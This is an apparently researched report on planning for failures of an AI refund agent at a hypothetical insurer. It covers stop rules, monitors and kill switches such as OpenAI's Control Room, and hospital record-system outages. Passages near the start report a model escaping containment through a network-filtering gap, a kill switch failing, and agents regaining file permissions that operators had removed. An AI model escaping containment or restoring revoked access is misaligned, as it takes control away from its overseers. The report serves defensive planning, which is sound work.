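Read-only mode protects money but not privacy, because an agent that can look up payments can still show them to the wrong person. If the fault might expose personal data, as when the output guardrail has failed, the insurer should switch the agent straight to search-only mode.

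Each mode needs permissions that the agent can't change. Kaynar and colleagues ran one variant in which agents could repair file permissions themselves, and DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. That ability is useful when a permission is wrong by accident, but it would also let an agent restore access that an operator had removed on purpose.

The wording of the agent's instructions can also help. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In its July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have made it doubt that the systems it found were real. In read-only mode, the insurer should likewise tell its agent not to issue refunds and also remove the key it would need to do so.

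### What triggers a stop

An alert is rarely certain, so an organisation has to decide what happens while people investigate it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out a rule that favours stopping. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

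This rule stops a run unless someone proves that it is harmless, whereas an ordinary rule would let it continue until someone proved that it was dangerous. The difference matters most when the evidence is confusing, because a team that can't make sense of an alert has to pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the rule as calling for an immediate pause, but the phrase "expected to" leaves some discretion, which makes the rule weaker than an automatic stop.

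The rule covers training and evaluation runs in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, then an unreleased model. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before human response. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

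OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to assess it. A run could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if both steps are completed on time.

In September it took even longer to stop an agent. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the agent had reached the internet from a training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a model escaped through a gap in network filtering on 20 September and that the kill switch failed. These appear to be the same incident. A deadline for deciding whether to stop an agent is of little use if the kill switch doesn't work. Even if the alert and the assessment had each taken the full half-hour, another 90 minutes passed before the agent stopped.

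By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop a research model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks the job's status and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh.

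If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject all requests from the jobs it covers. An agent therefore can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room, but a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Control Room stops only the model's output. A program that the agent has already started might keep running, so operators would still need the clean-up steps of a safe stop.

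Anthropic's classifier for its test environments, described earlier, blocks the action and ends the task before it alerts anyone. This is easier to justify in a test than in a customer's conversation, because if the classifier ends a test by mistake, the only loss is usually the time it takes to run the test again.

The insurer can also stop first and investigate afterwards, at least for refunds. At ten refunds a minute, the attacker would take about $150,000 in 30 minutes and $750,000 in two and a half hours. Stopping refunds within 35 seconds would limit the loss to about $2,900. The software should hold refunds as soon as an urgent alert arrives and release them only when someone has shown that the alert was false.

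### Who can order a stop

OpenAI's rule alerts three teams, which makes a response more likely but could leave each team waiting for another to act. The research team may also be reluctant to interrupt its own work. It would be safer to name one person on each shift who must decide whether to stop the run, and to let anyone on the three teams stop it sooner.

Anthropic found that automated monitors had flagged some of its training environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use too long. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A planner could require anyone who dismisses an alert to write down the evidence that it was false.

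In the system that OpenAI built for its long-running model, the monitor can pause a session and the user can resume it after checking what happened. This avoids waiting for a specialist, but the user also wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, so users could easily start resuming paused sessions without checking them.

Any member of the insurer's duty team should be able to stop refunds without permission, and nobody should be criticized for an honest false alarm. The payments risk manager or a deputy decides when refunds resume. The insurer also needs to agree in advance with the payment processor on who can stop payments by phone. Otherwise, if the company login fails, the processor might reasonably refuse to stop payments for a caller it doesn't know.

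Staff should test whether the stop switch works and measure how long it takes to stop the agent. They could have an agent issue a series of small refunds to test accounts, press the switch and record when the last payment goes through. If they only pressed the switch and checked for a green light on the dashboard, they could miss a payment key that kept working for another hour.

### The cost of stopping too readily

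Frequent false stops cost money and annoy customers. Staff also learn to ignore alerts or find ways around the switch. The first version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used a model to judge whether each answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. An operator who saw so many correct answers rejected could reasonably turn the monitor off.

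However, the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the agent is stopped. The researchers' later version let the agent revise its answer after a veto, so a mistaken veto did not necessarily ruin the result. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the guardrails described earlier, which also send the agent corrections. Across tests that included customer service and financial tasks, these guardrails fixed 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

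At that rate, the insurer would wrongly flag about 29 refunds in a full day. If every flag shut down the assistant, it would stop more than once an hour. If each flag held only the refund in question, staff would have 29 extra cases to check.

The same reasoning applies to a wider alert. Holding all refunds for an hour costs about $120 in goodwill, at 50 cents per delayed refund, while an attack could take about $300,000. A hold is therefore worthwhile if more than about one alert in 2,500 is genuine. Turning off the whole assistant for an hour would stop this particular attack no better than holding refunds. It would cost about $6,000, at 50 cents per unanswered message, so it would be worthwhile only if more than one alert in 50 were genuine.

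OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Starting cautiously makes sense when a pause does little harm, because false alarms provide evidence for adjusting the monitor. The same approach would be reckless for a car on a motorway, where a false stop could cause an accident. The insurer could begin by holding refunds on every urgent alert and reviewing the false alarms each week. If there are too many, it should correct the rule that causes them and leave the duty team's authority to stop refunds unchanged.

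## What happened to patients and staff when hospital record systems went down

Hospital outages are the closest evidence of what might happen when the hypothetical insurer holds its refunds and staff take over the work. Researchers have measured how much outages slow work, what mistakes people make and whether more patients die, though most studies cover a single outage or a single hospital.

### Slower work

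The largest comparison of individual patients, by Harrison, Siwani and colleagues (2019), covered six years of adult surgery. It matched more than 4,000 patients whose surgery coincided with an outage of over an hour with about 4,000 similar patients whose surgery did not. Operations that coincided with outages took 10% longer, as mentioned earlier, which would add about 18 minutes to a three-hour operation. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* gives a confidence interval of 8% to 12% for this increase and reports that hospital stays afterwards were 4% longer (1% to 8%). The study found no significant association with deaths within 30 days, according to a summary by AHRQ (2019), the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality.

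Part of the 10% may be an artefact. A six-hour operation is more likely to overlap with an outage than a two-hour one, so the outage group will contain more long operations unless the matching fully corrects for this. The study's setting also had unusually frequent outages. A physician writing on HIStalk, a health technology blog, calculated that the 176 outages amount to about one every 12 days, and had never worked anywhere with so many. Staff who lose their system that often probably cope better than staff who lose it once in three years.

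The Swedish breakdown mentioned earlier lasted much longer. In November 2017, the county shut down its record system for an update that was supposed to take 44 hours. The new version needed more server capacity than the county had, so the system soon went down again, bringing the total downtime to 96 hours. Researchers were already measuring workload in the county's emergency departments, so *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* can compare the outage with the days around it.

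| Emergency department | Substitute for the electronic patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, normal and outage | Patients per bed, normal and outage | High workload ratings, normal and outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping, a trauma centre | Shared spreadsheet | A full extra team | 3 h 56 min; 4 h 15 min | 0.42; 0.48 | 28.5%; 38.4% |
| Norrköping, a city hospital | None | One junior doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min; 4 h 50 min | 0.71; 1.59 | Not measured |
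| Motala, a rural hospital | Whiteboard | One doctor to assess arrivals in the daytime | 2 h 47 min; 2 h 51 min | 0.45; 0.47 | 22.9%; 41% |

Patients arrived at about the usual rate, so the longer stays in Norrköping probably came from the outage. Staff there had lost the list that shows who is in the department, how ill they are and what they are waiting for, and had no replacement. But with only three departments, nobody can separate the effect of the list from that of extra staff or a smaller building. Motala's department is compact enough for staff to see most of their patients at a glance.

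A whiteboard costs almost nothing, so the comparison is useful even if the whiteboard explains only part of the difference. The insurer's equivalent would be a plain list of held refunds that staff can read when the main system is down.

The measured delay in the laboratory depended on which part of the work the paper forms recorded. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) studied a 300-bed US hospital after a 2016 attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. Every system was off for about 48 hours, and staff restored them one by one over the next 48.

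The researchers compared 293 tests from the outage with more than 10,000 from the same period a year earlier. Tests took an average of 20 minutes longer, an increase of 62%. Results for troponin, a blood test that helps diagnose heart attacks, took twice as long. Four of the 15 kinds of test appeared to be faster during the outage, but the researchers had as few as seven samples for some of them.

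The true delay was probably much longer than 20 minutes. The forms showed when a sample reached the laboratory and when the machine finished with it, but hardly ever when a doctor received the result. Normally the computer delivers results at once. During the outage, staff read through the printouts, reported the critical results directly and sent the rest in batches by fax or by hand. The 17 employees the researchers interviewed described delays of several hours.

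Doctors and nurses added to the delay by ordering as many tests as usual, often without realising that the laboratory was working by hand. The laboratory can run about 6,000 tests an hour, of which people normally have to handle about 900. Without the network, they had to handle every test. The insurer should expect the same imbalance, because customers won't ask for fewer refunds when clerks take over from the software.

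### Mistakes during an outage

Mistakes are harder to measure than time because someone has to notice them first. One source of data is the safety reports that hospital staff file when something goes wrong or nearly does. Davis's *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* describes a study of three years of these reports from a large health system in the US Mid-Atlantic. Among 80,381 reports, the researchers found 76 that explicitly described a safety problem during downtime.

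Laboratory orders and results accounted for 37 of the 76 (48.7%), and ordering or giving medication accounted for 11 (14.5%). According to Davis, about 13% involved a general delay in care. The rest involved tasks such as imaging, registering patients, handing them over to other staff and looking up their histories.

In 35 of the reports (46%), staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one. They had carried one out successfully in only 21 (27.6%). The reports can't show whether procedures prevent most harm, because a procedure that works usually leaves nothing to report. In those 21 cases, something still went wrong even though staff had done what the procedure required.

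When the intensive-care prescribing system at a London hospital went down without warning, staff switched to paper. In an abstract from the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record.

| What went wrong | Errors | Errors involving critical medicines |
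|---|---|---|
| Prescriber gave the wrong frequency, left out a drug or duplicated one | 11 | 1 |
| Backup chart did not show how often to give the drug | 6 | 5 |
| The scheduled time had passed and nobody ordered an immediate dose | 5 | 2 |
| Staff missed a dose | 3 | Not stated |
| Nurse did not know how to use an additional chart | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the most useful for a planner. The hospital had prepared a backup chart, but the chart lacked a piece of information that staff needed for every drug. This omission led to fewer than a quarter of the errors, but more than half of those known to involve critical medicines, which patients can't safely miss or receive late. An engineer might have found the gap beforehand by trying to treat one imaginary patient using only the backup chart.

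Pharmacists double-checked 68% of the paper charts. The timing of the outage made it difficult to check more. The abstract doesn't report how many errors were in the unchecked charts or whether any patient was harmed.

It also gives no error rate for an ordinary day, and errors are common even when everything works. At the same symposium, Walsh, Metaxa and Mehta reported on 79 patients who had moved from the hospital's intensive-care units to other wards. The two areas used separate prescribing systems, so staff had to prescribe every drug again. In the first 24 hours, patients unintentionally missed 269 of 1,145 doses (23%). Missed doses and charting errors are different measures, but both studies suggest that copying prescriptions between systems is dangerous even without an outage.

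### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware attacks provide the best evidence on deaths, because there have been enough of them in the United States to study as a group. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Attacked hospitals may differ from others, for instance by having older computers, so the study compares them with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

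According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. Focusing on these patients is important because ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere after an attack, which would make a hospital's new patients no longer comparable with its usual ones.

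The 34–38% increase is relative to a low death rate. If 3 in 100 patients would normally die, that increase would raise the figure to about 4 in 100. Neprash told Levi (2023), while the study was still in peer review, that dying in hospital remained "a really unlikely event".

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies from 13 countries, cites an estimate from the same research of 69 to 76 additional deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, or about one a month. The estimate also implies that roughly 200 of these patients would have died without any attack, so the result rests on a fairly small number of deaths.

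The surgical study found no significant increase in deaths, but this doesn't contradict the ransomware result. If 1% of surgical patients die within 30 days, each group of 4,000 would have about 40 deaths. An increase of a third would add only 13, which could easily be chance. The outages in the surgical study were also much shorter than those caused by ransomware.

Ransomware can disable telephones, scanners, patient monitors and door locks along with the records, so nobody can say how many of the additional deaths were due to missing records alone. Losing one AI guardrail is a much milder failure, but an organisation locked out of its whole cloud account by an attacker is in a situation closer to that of these hospitals.

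British evidence on deaths is weaker and mixed. The WannaCry attack hit many hospitals in England's National Health Service in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found fewer admissions at the infected hospitals and no reported increase in deaths, but it calls deaths "a crude measure of patient harm". A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that affected hospitals scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index for 2017 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

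The attack is unlikely to have caused that whole difference. A score of 100 on such indexes usually means that the year's deaths matched the expected number, and WannaCry lasted about a week. Deaths in that week would have had to reach nearly five times their normal level to raise the annual figure by 7 points, and someone would surely have noticed an increase that large. The affected hospitals probably differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for.

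Patients at other hospitals can suffer too. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during it. Patients waited longer, and more left without being seen.

Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham's team of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near an attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The number of patients was probably very small, since one such survivor among 22 would give 4.5%.

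An AI outage could spread in a similar way. If several insurers lose the same AI supplier and all send customers to phone lines run by the same call-centre company, the combined calls could overwhelm those lines.

### How long outages last

The widest outage in recent years, on 19 July 2024, was short for most hospitals. It began when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers from attack. The update crashed the Windows computers that installed it, and someone had to repair each one by hand.

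*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%), using internet scans of hospital networks that the researchers were already running to detect ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Another 631 had no bearing on care or did something the researchers couldn't identify. About 58% of the detected disruptions ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

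These figures cover computers that stopped responding to scans from outside the hospitals' networks. Some hospitals may still have had access to their records internally, and others may have lost systems that such scans can't detect. The study covers only hospitals that use Epic, a common American record system, and contains no data on what happened to patients.

Recovery from an attack takes much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage, puts the average time on downtime procedures after a successful attack at more than 24 days, though a few very long outages could raise that average. After ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, its clinics stayed closed for about 11 days, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed*. The record system may have been down for more or less time than that.

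The insurer's inventory allows for gaps of between five minutes and one working day. Holding refunds for 24 days, at 240 an hour, would create a queue of about 138,000. A plan to hold everything until the guardrail returns works for an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused at most hospitals, but an organisation that has been attacked needs a way to process the most urgent cases in the meantime.

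### Planned and unplanned outages

The planned shutdown at Severance Hospital in Seoul, described earlier, went far better than any of these. The hospital wanted to replace its servers and chose 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when it had the fewest operations and emergency patients. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* explains that staff had a read-only copy of the records and an emergency prescribing program. The program ran inside Microsoft Teams, the hospital's messaging software, so it didn't depend on the servers that were off. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists had practised with it beforehand.

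Staff issued 22 prescriptions, including orders for tests, in the 90 minutes. On average, each took 18 minutes and 40 seconds from the doctor's order to completion. Nurses took about eight minutes to confirm an order, so much of that time was spent waiting for someone to respond to a message. Of the 93 users who answered a survey afterwards, 83 found the program helpful, but another 189 did not reply.

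The hospital gives no normal completion time for comparison. The 22 prescriptions came to only one every four minutes, and a weekday afternoon would test the program much harder. Staff had also copied the latest patient list into the emergency program just before the shutdown, which they could not do before an unplanned failure. The program normally updates its list at intervals, so after a sudden failure it would be missing anyone who had arrived since the last update.

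None of the doctors interviewed at two Norwegian hospitals for *No paper, but the same routines* had experienced a problem with a patient because of downtime. Advance warning may also help to explain this, because most of their outages had been planned. The unplanned ones had lasted up to an hour. The doctors still found outages hectic and troublesome, and the thought of one frightened most of the people interviewed.

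A ransomware attack can disable a hospital's fallback as well as its main system. Larsen and colleagues point out that hospitals' plans usually assume staff will still have a read-only copy of the records, but an attack may force a hospital to shut down every computer and backup. This is the kind of common-cause failure described earlier. Severance Hospital's prescribing program would also be unavailable if an attack disabled staff computers or Microsoft accounts.

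Planning doesn't make an outage safe, however. The 76 safety reports from the Mid-Atlantic included incidents during scheduled downtime. The Swedish breakdown also began with a planned update, and the county had known the date for more than a month. Clinical staff had asked for a full-scale test of the new version, but the county refused, mainly for lack of resources. The test would probably have revealed the shortage of server capacity.

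The Swedish figures combine the planned and unplanned periods, so they can't be used to work out how much worse the unplanned part was. The researchers suspect that the effect would be larger elsewhere, because the staff in their study had just spent two days using the backup routines. An insurer that switches off a guardrail for an hour's maintenance should have enough staff available in case the maintenance overruns.

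### Problems that recur

**Identification errors** appear in many of the accounts. The study of the 76 reports found that the main risks were in patient identification and the communication of clinical information. A record system normally attaches the patient's name and number to every order, sample and result. When the system is down, staff have to copy them by hand each time. Straw and colleagues cite laboratory staff who found wrong names and case numbers on specimens during an attack.

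Small error rates add up quickly when people copy numbers by hand. Suppose the insurer's clerks copy a policy number and an account number for each held refund, and get each number wrong one time in 200. About 1% of refunds would then contain a mistake. At the assistant's usual rate of 240 refunds an hour, two or three an hour would be wrong, and some of those could send money to a stranger.

**Lost warnings** make such mistakes more dangerous. Larsen (2018), in *Macroergonomics to Understand Factors Impacting Patient Care During Electronic Health Record Downtime*, describes record systems as providing new safety nets that staff have become used to. For example, a prescribing system may warn a doctor about an allergy. One study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that if staff missed an allergy on admission during an attack, they were unlikely to find it later on the ward. Nurses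 elsewhere described giving patients bells and whistles to use in place of the failed call alarms.

Warnings can also disappear while the rest of a hospital works normally. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* describes a heart intensive-care unit that lost its central patient-monitoring data in January 2026. The researchers chose this incident because the report was detailed, so the case can't show how common such failures are.

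According to *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, workarounds during downtime make errors both more frequent and harder to detect. These effects multiply. Suppose staff normally make 10 errors a day and electronic checks catch nine. If staff make 20 errors a day on paper and catch only half, the number that reach patients rises from one a day to 10. An insurer that moves refunds from its AI agent to clerks could see the same effect if the clerks' refunds bypass the output guardrail.

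**Slow communication** delays care even when somebody already has the information needed. In the hospital that Larsen and colleagues studied, test results could sit in a pile of printouts while a doctor waited for them. Senior nurses who normally followed every patient's progress on a screen had no time to ask about each one, so they had to trust that colleagues were keeping up. The consequences can be worse when telephones and pagers fail too. Some of the social media posts that Straw and colleagues collected describe patients dying while staff tried to reach a doctor.

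**Missing data** can make an ordinary task impossible. The same review cites hospitals where staff had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, or had lost the record of how much radiation a patient had already received. A cancer patient halfway through treatment depends on past data more than someone with a broken wrist does. Similarly, the insurer's staff could probably answer a general question about a policy without records, but they couldn't tell whether a customer had already received a refund.

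Paper records were sometimes unavailable too, even when hospitals used them every day. A senior doctor in *No paper, but the same routines* estimated that at night the old paper record had been available only 80–90% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the electronic one. Even with an occasional half-hour outage, doctors may therefore have had more information overall than they did with paper. But an outage is more dangerous now that hospitals have built their work around records that are nearly always available.

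### Why incident reports undercount harm

The 76 safety reports are fewer than one in a thousand of those the researchers searched. If staff had filed reports at the same rate during downtime as at other times, 76 reports would correspond to about 25 hours of downtime in three years. The hospital in the surgical study had 176 outages of over an hour in six years, an average of at least 88 hours of downtime every three years. If the Mid-Atlantic health system had a similar amount of downtime, its staff filed fewer than a third as many reports per hour during downtime as during normal work.

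Downtime is very unlikely to be that safe. The number is low partly because the researchers counted only reports that explicitly described downtime. A nurse who reports a late blood result may not think to mention why it was late. Staff also often file reports through the system that has failed, as Haase's team noted in a study cited by Straw and colleagues. By the time it returns, they may have forgotten the details or have a backlog to clear. Some staff wrote on social media that they had avoided reporting problems during an attack because they feared losing their jobs.

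Staff who report an event also have to judge its harm before all of it has appeared. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority examined 3,099 reports about electronic records, most of which probably had nothing to do with downtime. The people who filed them classed 89% of the events as causing no harm and only 15 events as causing temporary harm. Many of those judgements were no doubt correct. But if an outage forces a hospital to cancel a scan and the patient's cancer returns unnoticed, a different department may discover the harm months later.

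Researchers, like staff, struggle to get complete information during an outage. The forms in the laboratory study left out the slowest part of the work, and the second hospital's paper records were too incomplete to use. In Sweden, Norrköping had the worst crowding but no workload ratings, because the department couldn't spare anyone to collect them. The most overwhelmed sites tend to supply the least data, so averages across sites will probably understate how bad an outage was.

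Straw and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with posts from the discussion site Reddit. They identified 316 harms, 132 from published studies and 184 from posts. The posts revealed problems that the studies had mostly missed, such as people with migraine or mental illness who couldn't get their usual medicines. However, nobody can verify an anonymous post, and people may blame an outage for something that would have happened anyway. The 316 harms are best read as a list of things that can go wrong, because they don't show how often any of them happens.

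Some harm can't be identified from individual cases. If three patients in 100 would normally die and four die during an attack, no doctor can tell which one a working system would have saved, so nobody files a report. Neprash and colleagues could detect the increase because hospitals submit insurance claims for their patients whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. The insurer can use its payment processor's records in a similar way, because they list every refund, including those that no clerk questioned.

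## Writing a manual procedure that people can carry out

While refunds are on hold, about 240 requests an hour pile up at the insurer, some from customers who can't wait. Staff need written instructions for deciding which ones to pay and how. Three hospital guides show what these instructions should contain. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), from the US government's health technology office, lists 13 practices for record-system outages. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017) comes from a patient safety group linked to Harvard's hospitals. *Nursing Downtime Preparedness* (Elkind, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of advice into forms and checklists for nurses.

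The guides rely heavily on expert judgement. AMC PSO calls its recommendations consensus advice, not a standard of care, and the thresholds in all three guides are best read as sensible starting points. The guides are also about record systems. When ONC updated its *SAFER Guides* (2025), which include *Contingency Planning*, it added AI to a different guide, the one on organisational responsibilities.

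### When to start

Hospitals choose their response mainly by how long the system has been down. At Massachusetts General Hospital, whose method AMC PSO reproduces, a small team confers within 10 minutes to judge whether a fault is a one-off. Elkind and colleagues allow 30 minutes for assessment, then set out a limited response for outages of one to four hours and a full response for anything longer. An outage that runs into the next shift also gets the full response, however short, because the people who know what happened are about to leave. ONC recommends activating the backup site before an unplanned outage reaches two hours.

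The insurer's software will have put refunds on hold long before a 30-minute assessment ends. Staff can still use the hospital timetable to decide when to declare an outage, call in clerks and arrange a second shift.

ONC also counts a very slow system as down. It suggests looking up a test patient's order every minute and declaring a problem when the hourly average exceeds five seconds. An average would work badly for a guardrail because it can hide late checks. If 85% of checks took 0.4 seconds and the rest took 3 seconds, the average would be 0.79 seconds, within a one-second limit that 15% of checks missed. The count of late verdicts described earlier would show these delays.

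### Who is in charge

ONC wants the written policy to name one person in charge of clinical work during an outage and another in charge of the technology. The insurer could put the payments risk manager in charge of decisions and the head of the assistant team in charge of repairs. Different people should hold these roles, because someone absorbed in a repair may keep expecting the next attempt to work and put off calling for help. The claims manager would run the team of clerks, and a member of the duty team would send messages and keep a log.

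The procedure should also work for whoever is on duty. Elkind and colleagues describe an eight-hour network failure at a Californian teaching hospital on a weekend, when newer or stand-in charge nurses were often working. Planned outages there had always been at night, so many of the day staff had never been through one. Each unit had the instructions in a binder, but several units failed to follow the steps for entering their notes afterwards.

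### Records that staff can still read

Clerks can't judge a refund without seeing what the customer paid. ONC recommends a read-only copy of the records that is updated at least hourly, tested weekly, and set up so that staff can print from it. Staff also need a login that works when the usual one doesn't.

It is easy to keep a copy that staff can't fully use when they need it. A pharmacist who contributed to AMC PSO's guidance checked the pharmacy's backup computer and found that it couldn't open laboratory results, which pharmacists need for adjusting some doses. In a ransomware case that Elkind and colleagues describe, a psychiatric hospital lost its record system for 32 days and couldn't use its backup computers either. The insurer should keep its copy outside East, the cloud region that hosts its guardrails, and print a list of urgent cases at the start of an outage.

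An hourly copy can be missing up to 240 refunds. If the last update was at 09:05 and the assistant paid a refund at 09:40, a clerk using the copy would see two charges and no refund, and might pay it again. Clerks should check the payment processor's own list before paying anything.

### Forms

ONC recommends having enough paper forms to last eight hours, which would be 1,920 refund forms for the insurer. AMC PSO advises keeping forms short, matching them to the way people normally work and removing old versions. Elkind and colleagues add that staff need an example of a completed form, since many have never filled one in.

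A hospital risk manager told AMC PSO about a unit whose label printer stopped during an outage. Staff assumed the blood tubes no longer needed labels and wrote one label for the bag that held them. The laboratory reported results for the wrong patient, and a nurse caught the mistake only because that patient had not had blood taken. Clerks could make the same mistake by putting one cover sheet on a batch of refunds, so each refund form needs its own policy number.

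Each form should also have a printed serial number. If the clerk enters it as the idempotency key, the processor can recognize repeat entries and will pay that form only once. The binder should also include a log for mistakes. At another hospital, an eight-hour outage disabled the system for reporting safety incidents, and managers learned only three days later that a patient had received the wrong medicine.

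### Telling everyone

Messages about an outage shouldn't depend on the system that has failed. ONC rules out email, websites and internet telephones that share the failed system's infrastructure, and suggests a list of mobile numbers for staff to call in turn. The Californian hospital lost its desk and wireless phones along with its network. It had installed red analogue phones for such an outage, but they were unlabelled and the staff on duty didn't remember them.

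Elkind and colleagues recommend writing the messages in advance and numbering them, so that a manager can ask the operator to send message 1. Their template limits the subject to 30 characters and the text to 50. One of their sample forms combines the subject "EHR NOW AVAILABLE" with an instruction to follow downtime procedures. Anyone who read only the subject would think the record system was working again. A second person should proofread every stored message and send it to a few phones as a test.

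AMC PSO points out that staff need to know what still works, what doesn't, and when to expect the next update. The insurer's message could have the subject "REFUNDS ON HOLD" and the body "Use red binder. Questions still OK. Next text 11am".

### How many requests people can handle

Ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each item can clear 300 an hour if they never pause, or 2.5% of the assistant's 12,000 hourly messages. At a more workable load of 80%, they clear 240 an hour, or 2%. Reviewing every message at that load would take 500 people.

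The spare 20% is needed because requests don't arrive evenly. The table uses the *Erlang C formula*, a standard way of estimating waiting times in call centres. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary around an average of two minutes.

| Requests per hour | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 80% | 25 seconds |
| 270 | 90% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
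| 285 | 95% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 297 | 99% | 19 minutes |
| 300 or more | 100% | Grows until requests slow down |

Waits grow sharply near full load because a team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity. Suppose a team can handle 300 requests an hour and a burst leaves 30 extra in the queue. If 240 new requests arrive each hour, the team has room for 60 more and clears the backlog in half an hour. If 297 arrive each hour, it has room for only three more and needs ten hours, during which another burst will almost certainly arrive.

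If each reviewer takes a ten-minute break every hour, the team's limit falls from 300 requests to 250, and 240 requests take up 96% of it. The insurer needs 12 reviewers to keep ten seats filled during breaks.

### Cutting the work and ranking what remains

The refunds alone would occupy all ten reviewers, so they couldn't also answer thousands of questions. AMC PSO warns that hospitals, too, normally handle far more pharmacy and laboratory transactions than staff can process by hand. It suggests offering a shorter list of tests and deciding in advance which ones can wait.

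At 80% load, the insurer's ten reviewers have 480 minutes of working time per hour. The table shows one way to divide that time, using assumed numbers of requests.

| Priority | Request | Number per hour | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer who may be in danger | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Cover that ends today, or a customer stranded without help | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 3 | Refund needed urgently, for example to pay rent | 40 | 3 | 120 |
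| 4 | Other refunds | 110 of 200 | 2 | 220 |
| 5 | Everything else | About 11,700 | 0 | 0 |

Requests in the last row get whatever the software can safely provide, such as answers staff wrote in advance. The software may have no working classifier to sort the messages, so customers would have to choose from a short menu. Some fraudsters will say their refund is urgent, so the clerk should phone the customer back on the number already in the records. This call is why urgent refunds take an extra minute.

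Even with this ranking, 90 ordinary refunds an hour go unreviewed. Four more reviewers would stop the queue from growing. AMC PSO suggests organizing laboratory work like an assembly line, with less multitasking, and a similar change might help the clerks. If it cut each review from 120 seconds to 90, ten people could review 400 refunds an hour at full load, though they might also miss more.

In a 24-day outage, ten reviewers working around the clock would leave about 52,000 refunds waiting. That is far fewer than the 138,000 that would accumulate if the insurer held everything, but it is still unacceptable, so a plan for long outages needs extra staff from outside. AMC PSO advises hospitals to agree terms with an outside laboratory beforehand, and the insurer could do the same with a call-centre company. The contract should cover privacy, training and access to the read-only records, because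 there will be little time to negotiate these during an attack.

### Whether people are good enough reviewers

The best direct comparison of people with an automated check is the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the company's classifier caught 89%. Anthropic compared each tester's decision with the classifier's on the same command. A research vendor had recruited the testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. Nothing dangerous ran even when a tester approved a dangerous command.

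| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

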